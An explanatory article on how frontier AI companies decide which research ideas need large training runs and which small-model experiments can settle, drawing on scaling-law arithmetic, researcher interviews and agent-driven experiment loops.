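# What frontier AI researchers say needs a large training run, and what small models can settle

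## How a research idea reaches a large training run

Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build each generation through a few very large training runs and far more small ones. A *frontier run* is a training run at or near the largest scale that a leading company can afford at the time. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers first try most ideas in *small-scale experiments*, which use a small fraction of that computing power, often a thousandth or less. Researchers disagree about *transfer*, the degree to which a result found on small models holds on large ones.

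### Training, recipes and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token a little more probable. Researchers then measure the model's error, usually called the loss, on text they kept out of training.

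*Reinforcement learning (RL)* comes later. The model tries tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the optimizer adjusts it based on how its attempts score. This stage can now take more chip time than pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then spent four weeks on RL with about 10,500.

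Before either stage begins, a company has to settle on a *recipe*, the full set of choices for a run: the architecture (how the function's parts connect), the data, the optimizer, the settings and the schedule. Nobody can afford to compare two recipes at full size, so researchers extrapolate. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. In its simplest form it reads:

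error = E + A / C^a

Researchers fit the formula error = E + A/C^a to a series of small runs, then use it to predict the error of a large one. C is the *compute*, the arithmetic done in training or running a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). E is the error that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. A sets how much error lies above E at a given compute, and the exponent a sets how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows. If a were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the error above E by about 0.79, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

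### What a run costs

A short formula gives the compute of a pretraining run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps, according to the research group Epoch AI. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token, so only those active parameters count. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

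The formula also shows that "a thousandth of the scale" is ambiguous. Larger models usually get more data, so a researcher who shrinks a model normally shrinks its data in proportion. If both parameters and tokens are divided by a thousand, the small run uses a millionth of the compute. If the compute is divided by a thousand instead, parameters and tokens each shrink only by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand. For Beam, the first reading gives a model with 23 million active parameters, and the second gives one with about 740 million.

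Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that it helps to have a problem at a thousandth of the scale and to vet 100,000 ideas on it. The total compute this would take depends on what "scale" means. Those tests would use as much compute as a hundred frontier runs if each took a thousandth of a run's compute, but only a tenth of one run if each took a millionth.

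A test can be too small to be informative. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters, but that minimum doesn't apply to every test. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers used heavily tuned models, some with as few as 4 million parameters, to recover an advantage that one architecture was already known to have at large scale. To do so, they had to assume that both architectures level off at the same final error.

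### One idea on its way up the ladder

Researchers use a *scaling ladder*, a series of increasingly large runs between the smallest test and the frontier run, to check whether an improvement persists as size increases. Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks of a new variant of attention, the part of a model that lets it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Attention requires the model to store some information about every earlier token, and the new variant stores less.

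The researcher's company plans a frontier run with 100 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens. It uses the same ratio, a thousand tokens per active parameter, on every rung. Reflection also kept the ratio constant on its ladder, and Beam's final run used close to a thousand tokens per active parameter. The last column of the table assumes that each chip, or GPU, does as much work per hour as in Beam's pretraining, which took at most 4.1 million GPU-hours.

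| Rung | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long test | 100 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10^19 | a millionth | 75 |
| Medium run | 3 billion | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 | about a thousandth | 67,000 |
| Combined test | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | a hundredth | 740,000 |
| De-risking run | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 | about a tenth | 6.7 million |
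| Frontier run | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | all of it | 74 million |

The smallest test takes an hour on 75 chips, and the researcher can run it without anyone else's approval. The researcher trains two tiny models that differ only in their attention mechanism, then compares their error, speed and memory use. In Reflection's experience, a model this small cannot show that the variant is better, so passing mainly means that the code runs and nothing is badly broken.

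Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a small-scale test of attention designs for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team trained 1-billion-parameter versions on 45 billion tokens each. Each run took a day and a half on eight GPUs, or about a thousandth of the GPU-hours of the main run. Every version had about 32 attention heads, parallel units that look up earlier tokens, but the team varied how many separate sets of stored information the heads used. Versions with four, eight or sixteen sets did about as well as those with 32, while versions with one or two did clearly worse. Fewer sets also mean fewer parameters, so the team removed layers from the larger versions to keep the sizes similar and avoid mistaking an effect of size for an effect of attention.

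If the variant survives, it moves on to runs of several sizes, up to the medium run in the table. Reflection's team then calculates how much compute the change saves by solving the scaling law for compute. If the changed model reaches error L with compute C, the old recipe would have needed (A / (L − E))^(1/a) to reach the same error. Dividing that figure by C gives the compute efficiency. A result of 1.10 means that the old recipe needs 10% more compute to do as well. With an exponent of 0.1, a gain of that size lowers the error above the floor E by only about 1%. Reflection therefore treats any change in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise. It accepts a modification only if the saving holds from tier to tier and the change harms neither stability nor benchmark scores.

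Researchers use those benchmark scores because error alone can mislead. Hugging Face's team points out that a model trained on Wikipedia has a lower error than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but the model is not more capable. However, small models often do so badly on hard tasks that their scores mean little. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by using small models of different sizes to predict a larger model's error on a task, then using that error to predict its score.

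A medium run can also give misleading results because a frontier run may go through its best data several times, while a smaller run, which trains on fewer tokens, would use the same data only once. An idea that depends on fresh data would then look better than it is. Reflection shrinks each data source in proportion to the length of the run, so that a small model repeats its data about as often as the large one will.

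At this stage the decision passes from one person to a group. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean says that many people at Google run small experiments and present the results, and the promising ones get combined with something else.

Changes that have been accepted individually also need to be tested together. According to notes that a listener, gdymind, took at a talk by Dean, the advances in Google's Gemini 3 came from many small ideas worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8% each. If each idea saved compute and none interfered with another, ten ideas worth 5% each would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6. But changes do interfere. The attention variant might work well alone but badly with a new optimizer that someone else tested on the old attention. So the company trains a 10-billion-parameter model with all the accepted changes and compares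 the result with the projected curve. Reflection does this periodically at its next-largest tier, and a bundle that passes becomes the baseline for later tests.

The people who run pretraining as a whole make this choice, and they consider complexity as well as the measured gain. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini 3, spoke of having "a certain budget of complexity" in an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*. His team often chooses a slightly worse version of an idea because it is simpler. For example, a variant that saves 6% but complicates everybody else's code may be a worse choice than a simpler one that saves 4%.

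The next step is a *de-risking run*, a large rehearsal to find problems before the frontier run starts. The table lists it as a *near-frontier experiment*, one that uses roughly a hundredth to a tenth or more of a frontier run's compute. The combined test just qualifies too. TIMEWELL, summarising a 2025 talk by the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reports that OpenAI began several such runs a year ahead. The team started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time, and checked that each kept its benefit as the scale grew. In these runs, researchers watch the error curve, whether training stays stable, and whether the software works reliably across so many chips.

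Very few people then decide what goes into the run. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a company can easily add staff for data gathering or evaluation, but that enlarging the group that makes the final architecture and data decisions "seems impossible". There are also few pretraining runs each year, so an improvement that misses one has to wait for the next.

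By the time the frontier run starts, the staff have decided whether to include the attention variant. During the run, they compare the error with the forecast, test intermediate versions of the model, and choose whether to continue, repair something or start again. Beam matched its forecast. Hugging Face had to restart the main run of SmolLM3, a far smaller model, because of an unexpected scaling problem, despite weeks of testing.

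### Finding, confirming and fixing

People who discuss where AI research happens often don't distinguish between where researchers *find* ideas, where they *confirm* them by gathering enough evidence to believe that a gain will last, and where they *fix* the recipe by committing a frontier run to one set of choices. Dean covered all three when he told Patel that researchers at Google pick out ideas that work at small scale, see whether they work at medium scale, bring them into larger experiments, and then settle on a set of additions to the final recipe.

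A researcher who says that nearly all the work takes place on small models may mean finding ideas, while a colleague who says that only large runs count may mean fixing the recipe, and both can be right about the same company. Large runs also help researchers find ideas. Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Gemini, told Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* that scaling up reveals faults, and that these determine much of the research for the next model. He also said that some changes that help small models hurt large ones, so even after an idea works on small models, whoever picks the recipe has to guess whether the trend will hold.

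Researchers hold three broad views on the need for large training runs. One is that small models are enough for most research, and large runs mainly apply what the small ones have already shown. Another is that a company needs large runs to choose its training recipe, because too many small-scale gains shrink, vanish or reverse as models get larger. The third is that some things come only from frontier training itself, including *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing a task and do not fully write down.

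Which of these is right affects how fast AI research could speed up on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems took over most of the work of devising, coding and analysing experiments, they would still have to share the company's *experiment compute*, the research compute used for anything other than the final training of released models. The compute for one frontier run could instead run a million tests at a millionth of its size, a thousand at a thousandth, or ten at a tenth. If the small tests settle most questions, faster and better researchers could get much more out of the same chips, but if the decisive evidence comes from the tests at a tenth, they would soon be waiting for results. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, told Patel that experiments at the largest scale are the one thing that doesn't speed up, and Dean replied that more hardware is a good solution there.

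## The view that small models are enough for most research

Researchers who defend small experiments claim that a small fraction of a frontier run's compute is enough to find out whether most ideas work. If they are right, research depends more on the supply of good ideas, and of people or machines to test them, than on the size of the biggest experiment. They do not claim that a company can build a leading model without a large run.

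### What past breakthroughs needed

Ilya Sutskever made the historical case to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI and then the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He said that researchers tried many things to see what worked from 2012 to 2020, and that companies mostly scaled up one recipe from about 2020 to 2025. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks the field has returned to research, "just with big computers".

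Sutskever said that a shortage of ideas can hold research back, and so can a shortage of the compute and engineering needed to try them. In the 1990s, he said, some researchers had good ideas, but their computers could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks compute has since grown so much that it is no longer the obvious obstacle. AlexNet used two GPUs. The experiments in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used at most 64, which he thinks would equal about two current ones. He also suggested that even o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was not the most compute-heavy project in the world.

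Companies now have far more compute than this. In the interview with Dean and Shazeer, Patel heard an estimate that a top lab probably has a million times as much compute as it took to train the transformer. That would be enough to give each of a thousand ideas a thousand times the transformer's compute. Sutskever's argument is about the compute needed to prove that an idea works. He accepts that more compute helps a company build the best possible system, especially when its rivals all use the same methods.

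Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it and built on it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever conceded the point, replying, "Correct." The transformer's inventors could find the idea with 64 GPUs, but other researchers wanted evidence from larger runs before committing fully to one architecture.

Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which was brittle. Sutskever answered that SSI's research compute is closer to that of its larger rivals than it looks. SSI had raised $3 billion. He said its rivals had raised more, but they reserve much of their compute for serving customers and divide their research among product features and different kinds of data. When Patel said that OpenAI reportedly spent more on experiments each year than SSI had ever raised, Sutskever replied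 that it depends on what a company does with its compute. He also doubted that a company doing something different needs the largest scale to prove its case.

This doesn't really answer Patel's question, which was how anyone can tell a durable idea from a brittle one. Sutskever instead explained how much SSI can spend on finding out. SSI is relying on a research budget in the billions rather than on two-GPU experiments.

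Sutskever's list also includes only ideas that succeeded. Others must have looked good on a few GPUs and then failed, and the list doesn't show how many. A small experiment was not enough in Dean's own early work. He told Patel that his 1990 undergraduate thesis was on training neural networks with a 32-processor machine. Neural networks could solve toy problems that no other approach could solve, and he thought 32 processors would be enough to train really good ones. They needed about a million times more compute to work on real problems. Dean had picked the right direction, but no experiment he could run in 1990 would have shown him how much more compute he needed.

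The historical argument works best for ideas with large effects. If a new design halves the error on a task, researchers can see the difference on a few GPUs even when their measurements are noisy. Most of the changes that go into a new model have much smaller effects. The gains in Gemini 3 reportedly came from many ideas that each added a few percent, and a company needs a way to sort through thousands of such candidates.

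### Screening ideas by the thousand

Dean and Shazeer argued for a broader search in a February 2025 interview with Patel. Patel asked what would happen if a research community a thousand times larger searched for breakthroughs in parallel. Shazeer doubted that people had been searching that way as much as they could. He said everyone seems to want to run experiments at the largest possible scale, and called this "a human problem". He did not elaborate, but later in the interview he said that every researcher wants their own inventions to go into the final system, which would be one reason to ask for a big test.

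Dean followed with his advice to vet 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of the scale. If he meant a thousandth of the compute, the tests would use as much compute as a hundred frontier runs. If he meant a thousandth of the parameters and a thousandth of the data, they would use a tenth of one run. His remark to Patel that a small experiment might take an hour or two, as opposed to two weeks, suggests that he meant the smaller test. For the imaginary frontier run with 100 billion active parameters, a test with a thousandth of the compute takes about 74,000 GPU-hours, so finishing it in two hours would require 37,000 chips. The smaller test takes about 75 GPU-hours, so 40 chips could finish it in two hours.

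The company therefore has enough compute for the first round of tests, but the compute needed for the next round depends on how many ideas survive. In the same interview, Patel heard a guess that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working. Suppose this rate applies to all 100,000 ideas, so 2,000 are good and 98,000 are bad. Suppose also that the tiny test passes every good idea and a few bad ones, and that the company retests each survivor with a thousandth of a frontier run's compute.

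| Bad ideas that pass by mistake | Ideas left to retest | Share that are good | Cost of retesting, in frontier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,098 | 95% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 2,980 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 6,900 | 29% | 6.9 |

Even in the best of these cases, retesting costs about twenty times as much as the original screen. No company would pay for all of it. It would add intermediate sizes or retest only the few hundred ideas with the best scores, and the outcome would then depend on whether the tiny test ranks ideas in roughly the right order. The table also leaves out good ideas that fail the tiny test because they only help large models. A company that screens this way would discard those ideas without learning that they work.

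Small experiments also take researchers' time. Shazeer told Patel that he dreams of waking up with an idea, coding it and having some initial results within a day, and that this is very achievable at small scale. At one idea per working day and 250 working days a year, one person would need 400 years to test 100,000 ideas, while the experiments would use a tenth of the compute of a frontier run. At the smallest scale, then, researchers' time is scarcer than compute, which helps explain Dean's enthusiasm for automation. He imagined researchers gently steering an automated search instead of "hand-babysitting" their experiments, and said it would be very good if they could get through ideas a hundred times faster that way.

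In a 2026 panel discussion that The Transcript Desk published, the leads of Gemini said they still normally start with small experiments. When the host asked what they disagreed about, Shazeer answered that reality is a great way to get people to agree, because everyone can look at the results. Dean said they start small because researchers share a pool of compute and have to use it as effectively as possible.

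Two other remarks from the panel seem to support this view. One of the leads (the transcript sometimes mixes up the speakers) said that current models aren't much bigger than those of three or four years ago, yet do far more. Another said that each new generation of Flash, the smaller and cheaper Gemini model, has matched or beaten the previous generation of Pro, the larger one. Better recipes must explain a good part of this. Dean had already told Patel that changes in algorithms, architecture and data contribute at least as much to each new generation as hardware and scale.

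But a small model can improve because of a large one. Google makes Flash by *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to the panel, the method now needs just one excellent teacher. Somebody still has to train that teacher, so Flash's success is not evidence that Google could have skipped the large training run.

### Agents that run the experiments

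In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, used a very small language model to try the kind of automated search that Dean had imagined. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that he asked a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, to improve the 630 lines of code that train the small model. The agent repeatedly edited the code, trained the model and checked the result. In two days it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

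The public version of the system, autoresearch, uses one GPU, one file and one metric. Each trial gets the same amount of time, so the agent looks for the best model a given chip can train in that time. If Karpathy's 700 trials ran one after another, they lasted about four minutes each. An agent that judges ideas this quickly will tend to favour changes that help early in training, whether or not they help later.

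Karpathy therefore tried the 20 changes on a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and the improvements also held on a 24-layer one. Together they cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. This is the time eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on a combined score from 22 tests. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* sets that target in the rules of Karpathy's public training contest. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000.

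Most of the agent's discoveries were repairs and adjustments to an existing design. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists a missing multiplier that had made attention too diffuse, a group of parameters that lacked regularization (a restraint that keeps parameters from fitting the training data too closely), and an overly cautious limit on the attention window. The agent also found better starting values and optimizer settings. It found this much to fix even though Karpathy, an expert, had tuned the code himself.

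Karpathy showed that 20 changes carried over from one very small model to a somewhat larger one, but this doesn't establish whether they would work at much larger scales. The larger model's run took 14.4 GPU-hours (eight chips for 1.80 hours). Even the hour-long test at the bottom of the example ladder takes 75 GPU-hours, and Beam's pretraining took up to 4.1 million, nearly 300,000 times as many as Karpathy's run. nanochat's rules require that an improvement be principled enough to work across models of different depths. This is a good safeguard, but all of those models are tiny by the standards of a frontier company.

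If the 20 changes on Karpathy's list contributed equally and did not interfere with each other, each made training about 0.6% faster. A typical change would count as noise by Reflection's 5% threshold, though all 20 together might have passed. An agent that can run hundreds of cheap trials on a small model can accumulate gains that would be too expensive to measure on a larger one.

An agent that checks 700 variants in the same way will keep some that were merely lucky. The 24-layer run partly addresses this concern, since 20 changes that were all lucky would be very unlikely to cut training time by 11%, but a few of them may still do nothing. On a frontier run, a company could only accept or reject such a package as a whole, and Shazeer told Patel that improvements fail to combine well about half the time.

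Karpathy expects every frontier lab to do this. Kahn quotes him conceding that it is "a lot more complex at scale of course", because the labs' code is so much larger, but he regards the rest as engineering. In his plan, a swarm of agents tunes small models and then promotes the best ideas to larger and larger ones, without skipping any of the steps in scale that researchers use now.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for automatically finding good settings and architectures. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. A larger trial suggests that both sides are partly right. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents carry out about 10,000 runs in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model efficiently. The agents were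 very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh records set by humans to keep improving. This fits Sutskever's belief that ideas are now the scarce input, and it gives less reason to hope that many inexpensive trials will produce an advance like the transformer.

*Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also reports that Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 16.5 times that November and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results measure how well a model speeds up a program on one kind of processor, so they don't show whether a training recipe that suits a small model also suits a large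 one.

Clark describes a more relevant experiment, in alignment research. Anthropic gave a team of agents a problem in *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work too hard for them to check directly. At small scale, the agents found techniques that beat the one Anthropic's own researchers had designed, but when Clark wrote, that success had not yet carried over to a production model.

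Clark thinks that AI systems can't yet invent radical new ideas and may not need to, because most progress comes from patient engineering. But he describes that engineering as a loop in which people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. Agents may be able to take over much of this work, but they would still need a larger system to find out what breaks.

### Greenblatt's case for smaller frontier runs

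Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the argument further in an August 2026 debate with Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He does not work at a frontier company. He thinks AI systems could fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, after which four or five years of progress could happen in one. That could happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips only if research doesn't depend too heavily on very large runs.

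Greenblatt says a company can train an AI system by giving it eight GPUs, asking it to build the best possible model about the size of GPT-2, and rewarding it according to the result. The company can set thousands of such tasks, covering image and video models as well as text. Progress is easy to score, because a system trying to reach a certain error twice as fast can measure when it is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. Greenblatt also told Patel that improvements in machine learning usually add up without interfering with each other, but Shazeer, who has had to combine them for Gemini, says this fails half the time.

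Greenblatt's best example is reasoning. He believes researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to get interesting mathematical results from GPT-3, a 2020 model, if they had scaled the training up and done it well. He said a model with about a billion parameters may be enough to show that the method works. Bugs, badly chosen settings and many other details held researchers back. He told Patel that plenty of compute lets researchers "paper over" such mistakes, since a method can succeed in a large experiment even when they haven't set it up quite right. If he is right, researchers have needed large runs partly because they lacked skill, and better researchers, human or artificial, could make the same discoveries with less compute.

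Patel objected that many people were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the breakthrough came only once companies had enormous amounts of compute. Greenblatt answered that those researchers would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs, but he agreed that compute is very helpful too. This is hard to settle in hindsight because researchers now know that the method works. When they train a small model to reason and the first result is weak, they keep adjusting the settings until it succeeds, whereas in 2022 they might reasonably have given up.

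Greenblatt also quantified how much training recipes have improved. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and he estimates that Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took a little over a thousand times more. He thinks that with today's methods a company could use GPT-3's compute to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. So new methods help small runs too. But researchers may not have discovered those methods in small runs, because a lesson from a very large experiment can improve a small model just as easily.

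His idea of a small experiment also covers some work on large models. He told Patel that a company would pretrain models the size of GPT-2, do small fine-tuning runs on a far larger model (his example was GPT-6), and run a few experiments at frontier scale. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a frontier model can use very little compute, but somebody must first finish and pay for the frontier run that produces the model.

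Greenblatt argues that a company can choose to make its frontier runs smaller. It would give up some performance, but it could train more models, learn from each one and try again sooner. He thinks this has already happened to some extent, and cites prices as a sign. By his rough recollection, GPT-4 cost about $30 per million output tokens and Mythos costs about $50, a small increase for a period when compute grew so rapidly. He told Patel there were other causes too. Reinforcement learning benefits more from small models, and several very large runs had disappointed the people who made them. Because there are several possible explanations, the prices are weak evidence for any one of them.

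The scaling law gives a rough estimate of what happens if a company cuts its frontier run to a tenth of the planned compute. With an exponent of 0.1, the error above the floor E ends up about 26% higher. To make up the difference through better recipes, the company needs a tenfold gain in compute efficiency, equivalent to 47 improvements of 5% each that don't interfere with one another. In return, it can do ten runs at the reduced size with the compute planned for one. The trade is worthwhile only if the extra runs lead to improvements quickly, and Greenblatt thinks algorithmic progress has been fast enough for companies to lean toward smaller frontier runs.

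Even Greenblatt does not expect small experiments to settle everything. He told Patel that the hardest part of AI research to verify is probably the decisions about large experiments, where researchers get only a few tries. These decisions include which de-risking runs to do, how to choose settings when the evidence is unclear, and exactly what to include in the one big training run. He hopes that AI systems trained on many small tasks will develop the judgement for these decisions too, but thinks they might struggle most with them. He also said that near-frontier experiments have historically driven AI research and development.

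## The view that large runs are needed to choose the recipe

Several people who train leading models consider large experiments more important than Greenblatt does. They too try ideas on small models first, but they don't trust the results enough to base a frontier run on them. They think a company has to keep testing at or near full size to find the right recipe.

### Trends that don't hold

Sholto Douglas made this argument to Patel in March 2024, while he was at Google DeepMind. (He had moved to Anthropic by his 2025 return to Patel's podcast.) He said that many researchers keep long lists of ideas, and that the difficulty is deciding which to explore further "under very imperfect information".

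When Patel asked why the information was imperfect, Douglas described a chart in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which a smooth curve through the results of smaller models extends to the final model's result. A team can draw such a curve for its own recipe, but "you never actually know if the trend will hold". The trend has held very well for some architectures and changes, but other changes help small models and hurt large ones. The team therefore has to guess from the trend lines and its sense of what should matter.

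Patel said that for every smooth curve in a published report, there must be many failed runs whose curves soon went flat. Douglas agreed that there are "all these other lines that go in different directions". Companies publish the curve of the recipe they chose, so people who know scaling laws only from these reports see a more orderly picture than the staff did.

Douglas did not name a change that had failed in this way or estimate how many do. He said he had worked mainly on inference (running finished models), with some related pretraining work. His account is good evidence that Google's researchers met such failures and planned for them, but it doesn't show how common they were.

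Douglas had also guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster, so Patel asked why experiments don't get a larger share of the chips. Douglas replied that every pretraining team has to divide its compute between research and scaling up its best recipe so far. It can't put everything into research, because big runs yield information "that you don't get otherwise". A team that keeps improving compute efficiency in smaller experiments may have "gone off the path to actually eventually scale". He concluded that a company has to keep doing big runs at the edge of what it expects to work.

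### How good results can mislead a team

A team can leave that path even if every change it accepts did well in its tests. The reason is selection.

A change can score well in a small test because it helps models of every size, because it helps only small models, or by luck. For example, a hand-written rule for splitting up long numbers might help a small model that can't learn arithmetic patterns from its data, while a large model would learn them without the rule. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from the score alone, so a team that keeps the highest-scoring changes will keep some whose benefit disappears in larger models.

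Suppose the candidate changes have two kinds of benefit, those that last at larger scale and those that appear only in small models. Suppose also that the two kinds are equally common, equally large and independent of each other, and that luck plays no part. On average, only half of a winning change's measured gain will last. If a team accepts ten changes that each appear to improve compute efficiency by 5%, and none interferes with another, the small-model results imply that together they will multiply compute efficiency by about 1.63, but in the frontier run they multiply it by about 1.28.

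Repeating the small tests reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't screen out changes that help only small models, because their benefit is real at that size and appears in every repetition. Accepted changes also become the baseline for the next round, so later candidates have to improve a model that the team has already partly tailored to small scale. The small-scale results keep improving, so the team discovers the problem only when it trains a larger model and the benefits are missing.

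### Two changes whose curves cross

A small-model benefit can also turn into a loss. Take the example ladder again, where the hour-long test uses a millionth of the frontier run's compute. Let C be compute in multiples of that test, and assume that every recipe has the same floor E. The error above the floor is then:

- old recipe: 1 / C^0.1
- with change X: 0.94 / C^0.094
- with change Y: 1.03 / C^0.104

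Change X starts with 6% less error than the old recipe, but its error falls more slowly as compute grows. Change Y starts with 3% more error, but its error falls faster. The table compares each change with the old recipe at the same compute.

| Rung | Multiple of the hour-long test | Error above the floor with X | Error above the floor with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long test | 1 | 6.0% lower | 3.0% higher |
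| Medium run | 900 | 2.1% lower | 0.2% higher |
| Combined test | 10,000 | 0.7% lower | 0.7% lower |
| De-risking run | 90,000 | 0.7% higher | 1.6% lower |
| Frontier run | 1,000,000 | 2.1% higher | 2.5% lower |

A researcher who relied on the hour-long test would keep X and drop Y, and the medium run alone would not change the decision. The two curves cross at about 9,400 times the compute of the smallest test, just short of the combined test. At frontier size, the old recipe could match X with about 19% less compute but would need about 29% more to match Y. Most real changes have smaller effects.

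Companies have good reason to look for changes like Y, because their advantage grows as compute increases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, looks for better "slopes" in scaling laws, according to Summify's summary of a 2025 talk. In the formula, the slope is the exponent a. A team can't measure it with tests at a single size, however many it runs, so a team that screens every change at the smallest size would reject some of the changes it most wants.

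### Changes that work alone but not together

A change that helps at every size can still fail when combined with others. Shazeer's estimate that improvements fail to combine about half the time applies only to ideas that have already done well. Dean told Patel in the same February 2025 interview that Google never tries to combine most ideas, because the first experiment didn't go well enough. The changes that fail at this stage had looked promising and had held up when researchers scaled them individually.

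Statisticians call this an *interaction effect*, meaning that the combined effect of two changes can't be predicted from their separate effects. Dean's example was two seemingly unrelated changes, a better way of handling video data and a better way of updating the model's parameters. The new update method might suit video less well than text. Suppose each change improves compute efficiency by 5% on its own. Together they should give about 10%, but might give only 2%. A researcher who tests each one against the old recipe gets two correct results but misses the interaction, because neither test contains both changes.

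Testing every combination of changes soon takes too much compute, so the practical alternative is to test them in bundles. Ten changes need ten separate tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. Trying all the combinations would take about nine-tenths of a frontier run's compute at the size of the medium run in the example, and ten frontier runs' compute at the size of the combined test.

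Even if any two changes have only a 1.5% chance of clashing, a bundle of ten contains at least one clash about half the time. A real recipe can include many more than ten changes. TeamDay puts the number of researchers behind Gemini 3 at about 200. If each contributed one change, there would be 19,900 pairs, and the same rate would produce about 300 clashes. Borgeaud said his team is "really building a system at this point", and that people who think only of the neural network overlook everything around it.

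When a bundle of changes disappoints, one way researchers look for the cause is an *ablation study*, in which they remove one change at a time and see how the model performs without it. Dean said his colleagues did many of these for Gemini 3, according to gdymind. An ablation can expose a change that harms the rest, but it can also mislead. If two changes do the same job, removing either one does little damage because the other makes up for it, so both look useless even though removing both would hurt the model.

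Interactions can also depend on size, so a bundle that passes on a 10-billion-parameter model may fail on a model ten times larger. Shazeer told Patel that "there are more things fighting you" as a run grows, and that the staff don't always know what they are. They may have pushed quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, a little too far, or the data may be at fault. Each problem makes the model only slightly worse, so people may not notice it.

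Adding new capabilities causes similar trouble. In the 2026 panel that The Transcript Desk published, the host, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, said he was surprised by how much effort it takes to merge a new capability into a single model. He said it often doesn't work straight away, and the team has to make up for losses elsewhere.

### A single run at the top

Shazeer called the largest runs "N = 1 experiments", meaning that a company trains one model at that size. He said the company then puts brilliant people in a room to stare at the model and work out why it is or isn't working.

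Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, made a similar point in Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025). He said people don't realise how "chip-limited" AI research is, and that the models everyone uses are "our first shot". On that account, a released model is Anthropic's first attempt at that size rather than the best of several.

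This limits what a frontier run can contribute to the choice of recipe. Suppose the recipe contains twenty new changes and the model's error ends up 1% above the forecast. The staff couldn't tell from that result which change was to blame. They would need a second run that differed in only one respect, which in the example would take another 74 million GPU-hours. A frontier run can show that a recipe as a whole has fallen short, but researchers have to choose between its parts using pairs of smaller runs. They learn from the largest run how far to trust those smaller comparisons.

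Faster researchers can speed up a company's progress only to a limited extent, because the largest runs still take as long as before. In the interview with Shazeer and Dean, Patel put the length of a training run at three to five months. If a company spent eight months on research and then four on the run, making the research a hundred times faster would shorten the whole cycle from twelve months to just over four, so progress would be less than three times as fast.

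### Sutskever's email of 2017

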